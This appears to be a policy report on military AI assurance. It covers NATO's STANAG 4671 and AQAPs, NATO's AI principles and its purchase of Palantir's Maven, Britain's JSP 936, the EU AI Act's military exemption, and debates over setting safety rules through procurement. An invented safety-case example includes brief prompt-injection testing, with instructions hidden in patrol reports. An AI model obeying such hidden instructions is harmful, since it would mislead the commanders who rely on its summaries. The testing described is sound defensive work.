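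### STANAG 4671 and the airworthiness of drones

NATO's *STANAG 4671*, first issued in September 2009, covers fixed-wing military drones that weigh between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes at take-off and regularly share airspace with other aircraft. If one member certifies that a drone complies, the other members that ratified the agreement should have a streamlined process for letting it fly in their airspace. Without the agreement, each country might require different evidence about the same aircraft.

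STANAG 4671 takes most of its text from EASA's civil rules for small aeroplanes. It keeps the paragraph numbers, marks the paragraphs that don't apply to drones, and adds chapters on the control station and the radio link. It also draws on documents from Italy, Australia, Britain and the United States.

The first edition of the STANAG relies on DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for software. But because a drone carries no one, the STANAG grades failures by harm to people on the ground, including the drone's crew and maintenance staff.

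| Severity | Worst credible result | Software level if a single error could cause it | Level if the job is split between independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | An uncontrolled crash that could kill somebody | B | B for the whole system, C for each part |
| Hazardous | A forced landing that may destroy the drone but should kill nobody | C | C for the whole system, D for each part |
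| Major | An emergency landing on a site chosen in advance | D | D for both |
| Minor | A little extra work for the crew | E | E |

Each level is one step lower than civil aviation requires for a failure of the same severity. For the most dangerous failures, the drone's maker therefore does nearly the same work as an airliner's maker, but with fewer independent checks.

The STANAG also limits failure rates. Each kind of catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a million flight hours, which is a thousand times looser than the usual limit for airliners. If the technology cannot achieve that, a maker may instead show that all catastrophic failures together happen no more than once in 100,000 hours. At that weaker limit, an air force that flies 16 such drones for 1,000 hours a year each should expect an uncontrolled crash about every six years.

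A few provisions specify behaviour, which is rare in the schemes described so far. A drone that loses its radio link should follow a flight path stored on board and keep trying to reconnect. It also needs a way to recover from an emergency, such as flying to an unpopulated site. A contract for an AI agent could similarly specify what the agent must do when it loses contact with its supervisor, and a tester could check this by cutting the connection.

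The exclusions matter more for AI. The STANAG does not cover weapons release, the security of the radio link or the operation of cameras and other equipment, except where these could endanger the aircraft. It also excludes "non-deterministic flight", in which the route is not set in advance or the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements* (2019), the later edition of the standard, keeps that exclusion and also excludes cybersecurity. A drone would fall outside the agreement if a neural network steered it in ways its crew could not predict. A government could still certify the drone under its own conditions, but other members would have no agreed basis for accepting that certification.

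### How countries have used it

Britain's military aviation regulator certified the Protector, a large American-made drone, on 29 April 2025. The certificate lets the Royal Air Force fly it without geographic restrictions, even over cities. General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes the company as the first maker of large drones to earn such a certificate by complying with the NATO standard STANAG 4671. The company had been working towards this for more than 11 years, since January 2014.

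According to Airframer, General Atomics designed the aircraft to meet the standard's second edition, with protection against lightning and fire, anti-icing systems, and flight-critical software built to DO-178C. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) notes that such features are uncommon on drones of this size and says the design should simplify approval in other NATO countries. No law required General Atomics to include these features, but a drone that meets the common standard is easier to sell to many air forces.

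The makers also kept the flight-critical software strictly separate from the mission systems. The STANAG allows a drone to have special military modes, such as arming a weapon, that fall below its safety level, if they cannot interfere with the basic aircraft when inactive. The same separation would be sensible for AI. A model that interprets video could sit on the mission side, where a mistake might mislead an analyst but could not put the aircraft into a dive. The airworthiness certificate would then not show that the model interprets the video correctly.

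Australia, which is not a NATO member, also uses the standard. Its Defence Aviation Safety Authority accepts the third edition's software levels without adding a software requirement of its own.

### Quality clauses that reach the supplier

STANAG 4671 sets out what governments should certify. NATO controls how companies work through its Allied Quality Assurance Publications (AQAPs), which buyers write into contracts. Under STANAG 4107, members agree to use these publications and to accept each other's government inspections. If the Spanish navy bought a sonar from a Danish factory, Danish inspectors could check the work for Spain.

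The main publication, AQAP-2110, covers design, development and production. NATO (2016) issued Edition D in June and gave users until September 2018 to switch from older versions. The supplier must run a quality management system, a documented way of planning, checking and correcting its work. NATO adds requirements for defence contracts to ISO 9001, the general civil standard for such systems. Government inspectors get access to the supplier's premises and records, and the buyer can reject a product, a plan or the whole quality system without paying a penalty.

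These requirements apply only when a contract cites them. They are then mandatory for the supplier and its outside providers, according to guidance in NATO's *AQAP-2110-SRD.2*, so they extend down the supply chain. NATO's *AQAP-2105*, which has a chapter on software projects, describes the quality plan that a supplier must write for a particular contract and allows buyers to evaluate such plans before they sign. The plan can therefore help a buyer choose between bidders and later bind the winner.

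A quality plan for a language model could list the tests that the developer will run before each update, who must approve the results and what happens after a failure. An inspector could then confirm that the developer ran the tests. That would be more than the Pentagon gets from the four documents in its "unbiased AI" rules. But AQAP-2110 covers how a company works, and requirements for the product's performance have to come from the rest of the contract. A developer could follow its plan and still deliver a model that is wrong a fifth of the time, if the contract didn't require a lower error rate.

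### Principles for AI and a missing certificate

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability and governability are closest to what AI safety researchers study. For reliability, NATO wants AI tested for safety, security and robustness in its intended uses throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification. For governability, people must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles contain no test or pass mark, so two members could apply them very differently.

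In 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into practice. Managers of AI projects at NATO's own organisations periodically assess their compliance, and the board's toolkits are optional for members. The board's founding summary also commits NATO bodies to comply with a certification standard for responsible AI "once issued".

The board began work on that standard on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish it by the end of the year. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) described a "user-friendly" document with quality controls, meant to help companies and institutions show that new AI and data projects are in line with international law and NATO's values. By early December 2026, NATO did not appear to have published it. The board may have finished a version for internal use, or the toolkits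 may have taken its place.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The new version kept the six principles, took account of generative AI, and called for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The arrangement would draw on test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting technology start-ups. Sharing these centres would help smaller members, which could not afford to examine a frontier model alone. But the centres need a common standard to test against, and the strategy did not supply one.

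| Measure | Date | What it adds | Does it bind members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six principles of responsible use | 2021, kept in 2024 | Aims for the design and use of AI | As a political commitment |
| Review board | 2022 | Self-assessments for NATO bodies, toolkits for members | No |
| Certification standard | Due by the end of 2023 | Quality controls for AI and data projects | No published version known |
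| Shared testing | Planned in 2024 | Access to test centres | No |

No public STANAG appears to set requirements for the behaviour or testing of general-purpose models. A classified one could exist, though NATO's directive calls for standards to have the lowest possible classification. A rule that commercial developers had never seen would also have little effect on their products.

The working group for such a STANAG would probably start from existing standards. In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for organisations that develop or use AI. Because NATO prefers civil standards, the group would have to consider it. Adopting it would be quick and would fit the AQAP approach, but it would again regulate the developer's procedures more than the model's answers.

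Members would find it much harder to agree on how models should behave. The United States wants suppliers to permit "any lawful use", while another member might want a model that refuses to choose human targets. Both could record reservations, but if these conflicted on the standard's most important point, developers would have no common rule to follow.

### Maven before a common standard

On 25 March 2025, while the certification standard was late, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) announced the purchase three weeks later. The software combines data from many sources so that staff can plan and follow operations, and it includes large language models. According to DefenseScoop, NATO took only six months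 to go from a written requirement to a purchase, making this one of the fastest procurements in its history. NATO did not disclose the price.

American commands around the world already relied on Maven, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). This probably made it easier for NATO to choose Maven, since its headquarters exchange plans with those commands every day. By August 2025, Maven was in use across Allied Command Operations. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) describes the centre training its staff so it could use the software in the exercises it directs, which are NATO's largest.

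Those exercises could make the product a de facto standard. Polish or Dutch officers who have practised on Maven will find it easier to work with NATO if their own country's headquarters has it too. If a Polish headquarters with different software sends NATO a list of suspected tanks, each entry needs a position, a time and some measure of confidence in a format that Maven can read. If everybody adopts Maven's format, Palantir's engineers will have decided something that national experts would normally debate in a working group.

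A common product makes forces more compatible years before a STANAG could, but it is a poor substitute for a safety standard. Two headquarters might both label a vehicle "80% tank", but unless someone has tested both systems on the same pictures, one system's label could be right eight times in ten and the other's five. A STANAG could require that test. A government can also enter a reservation to a STANAG, but it has no vote on a software update. It is unclear which language models NATO's version of the product uses. If they are the same as in the American version, a dispute in Washington like the one over Claude could change the tools of every NATO headquarters.

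The terms of NATO's contract are not public, so it is unclear whether they include good accuracy tests or cite the AQAPs. One commander, Vice Admiral Morley, sounded cautious about the system after it had reached his colleagues. He told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," and added that AI should support decisions under clear constraints.

NATO also buys computing from ordinary commercial suppliers. In November 2025 Google Cloud announced a contract to supply NATO's communications agency with a cloud system that includes AI services and is cut off from the internet, for use by a joint training and analysis centre. The isolation is purely a security measure, like the Pentagon's cloud levels.

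### From military specifications to civilian industry

ISO 9001 is the best example of a civilian standard that grew out of allied military specifications. In 1959 the Pentagon issued MIL-Q-9858, which required contractors to run a quality programme instead of relying on inspectors to find bad parts at the end. NATO built its first AQAPs on the same idea in the late 1960s. Britain adapted them for its defence suppliers and then, in 1979, for industry in general as BS 5750. BS 5750 became the main basis for ISO 9001 in 1987, and companies with no military customers, from food producers to hotels, now hold ISO 9001 certificates. NATO's AQAP-2110 now builds on ISO 9001 in turn.

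This history fits the first section's cost model. Running separate quality systems for army orders and other work would have been expensive, so factories used one for both. Other buyers could then ask for the certificate instead of sending their own inspectors. However, the change took nearly three decades, and it spread only a method of management, because ISO 9001 does not set technical specifications for products.

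More recent examples are narrower. NATO and industry representatives jointly wrote a guide to applying AQAP-2110 in companies that already follow EN 9100, the European quality standard for aviation, space and defence. NATO's *Quality management systems* guide also appeared as a European standard, EN 9137. Civil standards bodies therefore publish a NATO text, but mostly companies with defence contracts read it. Japan's coast guard, a civilian agency, benefits from a NATO standard through its equipment instead. It flies a maritime version of the Protector, an aircraft that General Atomics designed around that standard.

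NATO has a procedure for handing a standard to a civil body in special circumstances. The civil body may publish it with or without changes, and NATO can then cancel its own text and adopt the civil one. NATO doesn't charge for its standards and tries to keep them unclassified. If it ever published a certification standard for responsible AI, civilian buyers could copy the tests.

A common standard would also give developers a stronger reason to comply. Suppose a developer could earn $10 million a year from each of ten members before testing costs, but each member required a different test costing $12 million a year. The developer would lose money on every sale. If all ten accepted the same $12 million test, it would keep $88 million a year. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* links innovation to the members' 2025 pledge to invest 5% of their national income in defence and security,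 so the market for such a standard should grow. Any improvement to civilian models would depend on what the test measured. If it required a military data format, for example, a developer could add that to the NATO version alone.

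## Britain's rules for dependable military AI and Europe's military exemption

NATO has principles for military AI but no published test, so its members have to write their own rules. Britain set out its rules in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). JSP 936 covers much more than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. For example, it applies to a language model that helps with personnel decisions. It excludes search engines and predictive text, and it also excludes office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot if little depends on their output.

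### Accountability and risk ratings

Each main branch of the Ministry of Defence, such as the army or the navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that AI projects have suitable checks and named people in charge. The officers do not test or certify systems themselves. Every year the branch's board sends a statement, backed by evidence that auditors can inspect, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's report on the first year, lists 17 organisations that had appointed such an officer.

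Project staff rate the ethical risk of each use of AI on a five-level scale, based on likelihood and impact. A branch can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent under-secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating measures the risk that remains once safeguards are working, so optimism about a safeguard can lower the level of approval a project needs. For example, a tool that ranks soldiers for promotion might carry a severe risk of bias, but only a moderate one if an officer reviews each ranking. The army itself could then approve the tool, although the tool's fairness would depend on how carefully the officer reviews the rankings.

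If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it. Section 1533, the American law on assessing AI models, does not require this.

### What a project must show

The Ministry of Defence requires each project to define the conditions in which its AI will work and to set performance targets for those conditions. Testers must cover the full range, including the extremes, and show that the system stays safe outside it. Developers train the model on one set of data and test it on a second, and a separate team verifies it on a third. After an update, testers must check old behaviours as well as new ones.

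JSP 936 accepts that engineers cannot trace requirements through a trained model in the way DO-178C calls for. They must instead show that the training method and data meet the requirement's intent. If too much remains uncertain, the ministry must not adopt AI for that use.

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. A project can argue that its system is at least as good as the people or software it replaces, which gives testers a baseline. But someone then has to measure how often people make mistakes, and few offices keep such records.

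The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has added an *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the law firm Burges Salmon regards as an important guide to the evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

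### How the rules reach suppliers

JSP 936 binds Ministry of Defence staff, and a company has to follow only what they write into its contract. Staff must require a supplier to demonstrate its competence and to explain why any outside software it uses does not undermine confidence in the result. JSP 936 only recommends that they consider asking for access to data, algorithms and models.

The Ministry of Defence also requires a record of where all training and test data came from and whether its use was legal and ethical. This would be much harder for a frontier developer than for a company that makes drone-detection cameras, which could list its pictures. Under JSP 936, buying teams should fill the gaps when commercial software comes with weaker evidence, for example by running their own tests.

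### A safety case for a model that summarises reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. JSP 936 requires staff to add AI hazards to the safety case of the wider system, such as a ship, but does not clearly require a separate safety case for an office tool. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a similar method for the Pentagon, built around "assurance claims".

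Suppose a British headquarters wants a language model to summarise patrol reports. The stated use covers only reports in English, requires trained analysts to check each summary against the original, and excludes using the summaries to choose targets. The main claim is that commanders will not receive more summaries with serious errors than they did when analysts wrote them by hand. The figures below are invented.

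| Supporting claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might object |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely makes a serious mistake | 18 serious mistakes in 3,000 summaries (0.6%), against 1% for handwritten ones | The 1% comes from 3 mistakes in 300 summaries, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Analysts catch most of its mistakes | In a trial, analysts found 140 of 200 planted mistakes | They knew about the trial and may check less carefully after months of good summaries |
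| Hidden instructions in a report cannot control the summary | Testers hid instructions in 500 reports, and the model followed none | An enemy will try instructions that the testers did not think of |
| Updates do not make the model worse | The headquarters repeats the first test before accepting a new version | Judging 3,000 summaries at ten minutes each takes 500 hours |

At 50 summaries a day, the model would make about 110 serious mistakes a year. Analysts would miss 33 of them at the trial's rate, far fewer than the roughly 180 mistakes expected in handwritten summaries. But if analysts grew careless and caught only a fifth of the model's mistakes, they would miss 88. If the true rate for handwritten summaries was also only 0.2%, those summaries would contain about 37 mistakes, and the main claim would be false even though every test result in the table was accurate.

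The reviewer should also ask who decided which mistakes were serious. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, shows that leaving out disputed questions raises a model's reported accuracy. If the headquarters dropped every summary on which its judges disagreed, the 0.6% could fall without the model improving.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases, flexible and cost-efficient, but warns that two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case. Auditors need to understand both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to withhold part of the argument as a trade secret.

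British forces have also seen a safety case fail. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

### Do buying offices have the expertise?

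The officers responsible for AI all reported a shortage of qualified staff in their first annual statements, and the Ministry of Defence calls it their most significant challenge. The ministry also reports a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms" and admits that some of its organisations lack the maturity to be "intelligent customers". It had little reason to exaggerate these problems, although it does not say how many experts it lacks.

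CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that buying teams have never had the resources to judge whether a model is reliable, and cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry which found that AI expertise had limited influence on buying decisions. Contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the monitoring that JSP 936 requires. The ministry's standard intellectual property conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but were not designed for training data or model weights.

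Buyers now also have less time. Since April 2026, software and AI have gone through a three-month fast-track process, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average. Three months is enough for a well-staffed team to do its own testing, since three analysts could judge the 3,000 summaries in a little over a month. A team without enough analysts would have to rely mostly on the supplier's tests.

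The ministry has begun to build its own capacity to buy and test AI. It runs a training course called "How to buy AI" and has a testing platform, the AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The platform tests models in realistic and hostile conditions. CSIS wants the platform to have permanent funding and the ministry to publish the minimum evidence for each risk rating.

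Record-keeping is also weak. The ministry keeps no central record of AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces, according to a freedom of information response reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). JSP 936 requires a label on documents made with AI that falls within its scope, but these labels are of limited use for oversight if nobody counts them centrally.

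### SIPRI's study of three countries

Weak links between policy and contracts also exist outside Britain. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examines how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are speeding up their purchases of AI. It presents the three countries as illustrations, not as typical cases.

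Military units in Ukraine can buy more than 1,000 products directly from an online market run by Brave1, a state initiative. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public. The Ukrainian government does not intend to regulate AI in defence. In the United States, the 2023 Replicator plan aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, using agreements that bypass the usual purchasing regulations. Britain's 2024 procurement model allows at most five years for equipment and three for digital projects, and favours delivering a basic version early and improving it in use.

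All three countries are working more closely with suppliers, buying in shorter cycles and trying new ways to check what they buy. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that it "remains difficult to establish" how the countries apply their commitments to responsible AI in this faster process. Britain's procurement model does not specify how those commitments affect a purchase. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for standard contract language on independent testing, but Goussac and Boulanin could not tell how such guidance works on a shorter timetable. Contracts that outsiders cannot see may contain strict terms.

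Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds one firm duty under international law, requiring the states that joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. But software that summarises reports may not count as a weapon, and it is unclear when an updated model counts as new.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments publish the error rates, confidence thresholds and test methods they expect. Suppliers could then design for them from the start, and civilian buyers could copy them.

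### Comparison with the American approach

Britain is more open about its general rules than the White House, which has not published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Anyone can read the main part of JSP 936. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to an undated page from AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. A supplier can therefore learn that severe risks are referred to the top of the ministry, but not how officials decide that a risk is severe. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy among its concerns.

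Britain and the United States both mostly leave error limits to individual projects, but they differ over what a model may refuse to do. The Pentagon wants suppliers to permit "any lawful use", while Britain's JSP 936 neither requires this nor protects a supplier's own limits. If British officers wanted a model to do something that its developer prohibits, the outcome would depend on the contract.

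Britain also has less bargaining power because it relies on American technology. British users, too, lost access to two models under the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe fears of a "kill switch" in Westminster and call for mandatory testing. No public evidence shows that JSP 936 has led a developer to change a model it sells to civilians.

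### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act of 2024, exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for it: the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for regulating lethal force.

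Many AI products have both military and civilian customers. Recital 24 explains how the exemption applies to these products. The recital is part of the preamble and guides courts, but does not bind them by itself.

| Example | What the Act covers |
|---|---|
| A company sells software that finds vehicles in satellite pictures, but only to armies | Nothing |
| It sells the same software to armies and traffic planners | The software, which the company must make compliant, but not the armies' use of it |
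| An army adapts a civilian chatbot for intelligence work | The civilian chatbot, but not the army's use of it |
| A police force borrows a military system to watch crowds | The police's use, and the police must make sure the system complies |

Frontier developers sell mainly to civilians, so the EU's AI Act applies to them even if armies also buy their models. Since August 2025, it has required developers to document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft.

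A developer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, fifteen times the most that a 2025 Pentagon contract could pay in a year.

Civil law can therefore affect military products. If a developer tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge because of the Act, and then installs the same weights on a classified network, the army benefits from the test. Britain's JSP 936 advises projects to use civil standards where possible and then address the "military delta", the extra demands of military use. CSIS likewise proposes counting a civilian AI certificate as the first stage of a defence certificate.

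The developer could still retrain the model or remove its filters for military customers, and Article 2(3) would exempt the resulting system if it served only military purposes. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover the model inside that system, because Article 2(3) mentions AI systems, while the duties on developers of general-purpose AI concern models.

In the 37 British and EU documents that *Beyond accuracy* examined, civil rules also leave important decisions about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies, though they expect testing and oversight. An army that adopted these rules would still have to decide how many wrong summaries to accept.

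## Arguments for and against setting safety rules through military purchasing

The European Union's AI Act covers frontier developers whether or not they sell to a military. The United States has no equivalent law, so anyone who wants safety rules there soon must either wait for Congress or use the contracts the government already signs. Specialists disagree about how much those contracts can do, partly because they have different rules in mind. A rule can bind the supplier, such as a duty to test a model, or the military, such as Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Contracts are much better at enforcing rules on suppliers than rules on the military.

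### The case for using contracts

Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company and a German reserve officer, argues for using procurement to govern military AI in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She writes that states need not wait for new international agreements, because officials already have to specify what they want when they buy something. Contracts also have the advantage of speed. The Pentagon and OpenAI changed their surveillance terms within days of announcing a deal, whereas the Pentagon seems to have published no security rules for AI suppliers almost a year after Congress ordered them in Section 1513. But officials can remove a safeguard just as quickly, as the "any lawful use" clause shows.

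Allenhöfer also wants to influence systems while companies are still designing them. Engineers choose the training data, the software structure and the means of human control early, and changing these later is expensive. A requirement in the call for bids can affect those choices. This works well for a targeting system built to order. But a frontier developer has usually trained its model before the Pentagon asks for bids, so a new requirement can affect only the filters, some further training or the next model.

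A buyer can demand evidence a regulator may have no power to request. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which developers would predict the dangers of their own future models. Allenhöfer also proposes requiring suppliers to accept a new legal review whenever an update changes a system enough to warrant one, and to make any changes the review requires.

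The Pentagon has had trouble getting such evidence. In 2021 its Defense Innovation Unit, which works with technology companies, asked suppliers to explain on worksheets how they measured performance and prevented manipulation. A year later, according to Toh and Ayoub's Brennan Center report *The Business of Military AI* (2026), the unit found that suppliers tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers, which makes a right to information much less useful.

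The buyer can enforce safety rules simply by withholding payment, without prosecuting anyone. This works only if the buyer can manage without the product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the government would have used its powers to keep the model if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. Moving classified work to other models then took more than six months. A buyer that dependent would mostly hurt itself by rejecting a delivery. The buyer also decides whether to enforce the contract at all, and members of the public harmed by the product generally can't enforce it because they aren't parties to it.

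Contracts can also reward companies that invest in safety. Allenhöfer would exclude any product that fails verifiable tests of compliance with the laws of war, then give extra points for qualities such as robustness and traceability. In an invented example, a buyer awards up to 40 points for performance, 40 for price and 20 for safety. A careful company scores 34, 30 and 18, a total of 82, and beats a cheaper rival that scores 34, 38 and 8, a total of 80. If the buyer shifts ten points from safety to price and scales the scores to match, the rival wins by 85.5 to 80.5. The careful company then loses the contract because it spent money on safety, so it has good reason to spend less next time.

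Allenhöfer expects that if several large buyers used similar criteria, manufacturers would apply them to all their products. She compares this to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because making a single version is cheaper. But she is writing about defence manufacturers, which sell mostly to armies. For a frontier developer with millions of civilian customers, the effect depends on how much a separate military version would cost, and for rules about behaviour that is often little. The buyers would also have to agree on criteria, but Britain's rules have no counterpart to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use".

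### Private terms and short-lived rules

Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for governing surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence work. She objects mainly that a contract binds only those who sign it, and even they may not control how the military uses a model. Claude, for instance, reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven system, so a separate commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic may have governed some of that use. A developer could therefore negotiate a limit with the Pentagon that doesn't apply to the copy another contractor supplies.

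The government can reduce this problem by putting the same clause into every contract and requiring contractors to pass it on to their subcontractors. Tillipman herself has described how statutes, executive action and informal preferences can turn a contract term into a general condition of sale. A common clause still leaves out any developer that doesn't sell to the government, directly or through a contractor.

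Remedies are also weak when the rule limits the buyer. If an agency uses a model in a way the contract forbids, a supplier under an ordinary federal contract typically has to keep working and seek money later. Ending the contract may stop future misuse, but it can't undo surveillance that has already happened. Tillipman thinks a developer's filters may protect better because they can block a request immediately. That protection lasts only as long as the buyer accepts the filters.

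Secrecy makes these terms hard to judge. The public learned about OpenAI's changes from a memo that its chief executive posted on social media, and never saw the full contract. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the use of opaque AI in secret national security work a "double black box". Toh and Ayoub add a third layer, the confidential deals between suppliers and the government. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full list of the military's AI tools would help an enemy, but purchasing rules don't have to be secret. GSA published two drafts of its AI clause and changed the text after contractors objected, which is much closer to ordinary rule-making than the Pentagon's negotiations with OpenAI were.

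Rules that depend on executive policy can also change quickly. A comment published by the University of Oxford notes that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 contract. The Pentagon reversed that policy six months later, under the same president. In June 2026 President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum that had come with a framework of banned uses and minimum safeguards for national security AI. The privacy group EPIC criticizes the new memorandum for containing no such framework in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Toh and Ayoub had found the old safeguards weak, partly because officials could renew waivers indefinitely. In March they asked Congress to strengthen the safeguards and make them law, but Congress had not done so when the president withdrew them.

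Flexibility has some value, because a rule about AI can become obsolete within a year, and a later government could restore safeguards as quickly as this one removed them. But a requirement that may soon disappear gives suppliers a weak incentive to spend years on safer designs.

### Faster buying and weaker checks

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center and Gledhill of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argue that the push for speed weakens the checks that make purchasing rules worthwhile. In October 2025 they criticised a Senate proposal for an alternative testing route that would rely substantially on contractors to test their own products and would blur the line between developmental and operational tests. If a drone loses its target in a developmental test, engineers can treat that as a fault to fix, but the same result in a final operational test is a reason not to buy the drone.

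One argument for requiring tests is that skipping them doesn't reliably make buying faster. The best example offered is an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, for which the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion. In 2022 auditors found that officials had still not defined the minimum level of user acceptance the headset had to reach. A congressman later disclosed that most soldiers who tried it had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army spent about $1.5 billion without choosing an effective prototype. An early test with a clear pass mark might have saved years.

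Supporters of reform have a reasonable answer. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article describes new Pentagon executives who can each oversee several programmes and move money towards the systems that work. Officials could then try five products cheaply and drop four. This approach depends on strict testing, because somebody has to find out which product works. The danger is making a large commitment to a product before anybody knows whether it works. Toh and Gledhill objected for that reason to another Senate proposal, which would have allowed the Pentagon to start large-scale production of some technologies without a prototype.

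The Pentagon also knows less and less about what it pays for. Toh and Ayoub report that Congress has raised to $10 million the contract value above which suppliers may have to certify their cost data, and has exempted companies that don't usually sell to the military. Cost data doesn't show how a model behaves, but a buyer that relies on a supplier's word for both price and testing can verify little about what it is buying.

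### Suppliers who help to write the rules

Goussac and Boulanin's study of military purchasing points out that closer work with suppliers can help officials ask whether they need AI at all, but warns that it can also let industry shape the military's requirements. The risk is greater with frontier models because only a handful of companies make them. A dominant supplier could propose a test that its own model passes easily and a rival's fails, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

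Toh and Ayoub describe suppliers who are already close to decisions about AI safety rules. The Pentagon relied on Scale AI, one of its suppliers of language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models. Executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab became lieutenant colonels in an Army Reserve unit that advises on AI, though the Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies. Industry leaders have urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that they have tested their own software. Toh and Ayoub compare such self-certification to the authority the FAA delegated to Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

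None of this proves that a supplier has written a rule to suit itself. Officials need the companies' technical knowledge, and good standards often start with industry, as the Section 508 form for describing software's accessibility did. Companies would still have influence if Congress made the decision. AI investors and companies formed a political fund in August 2025 to oppose candidates who want to slow the technology down. But a public process at least lets rivals and outsiders object, while nobody outside a private negotiation knows which terms the supplier proposed.

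### Military reliability and public safety

Many arguments for setting safety rules through military purchasing depend on the assumption that a model reliable enough for soldiers will also be safer for everyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that certifying reliability does not hinder military strength, because it ensures AI works when commanders need it. That gives the Pentagon a self-interested reason to demand careful testing. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that military and civilian safety standards can set precedents for each other. Both markets have long used the same engineering methods to prevent dangerous failures.

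Reliability means only that a system does what its user wants. A dependable weapon is safer for the soldiers beside it but more dangerous for the people it targets. Public safety also depends on who uses a system and for what purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that nobody can certify a system as safe in general; aviation authorities, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that type.

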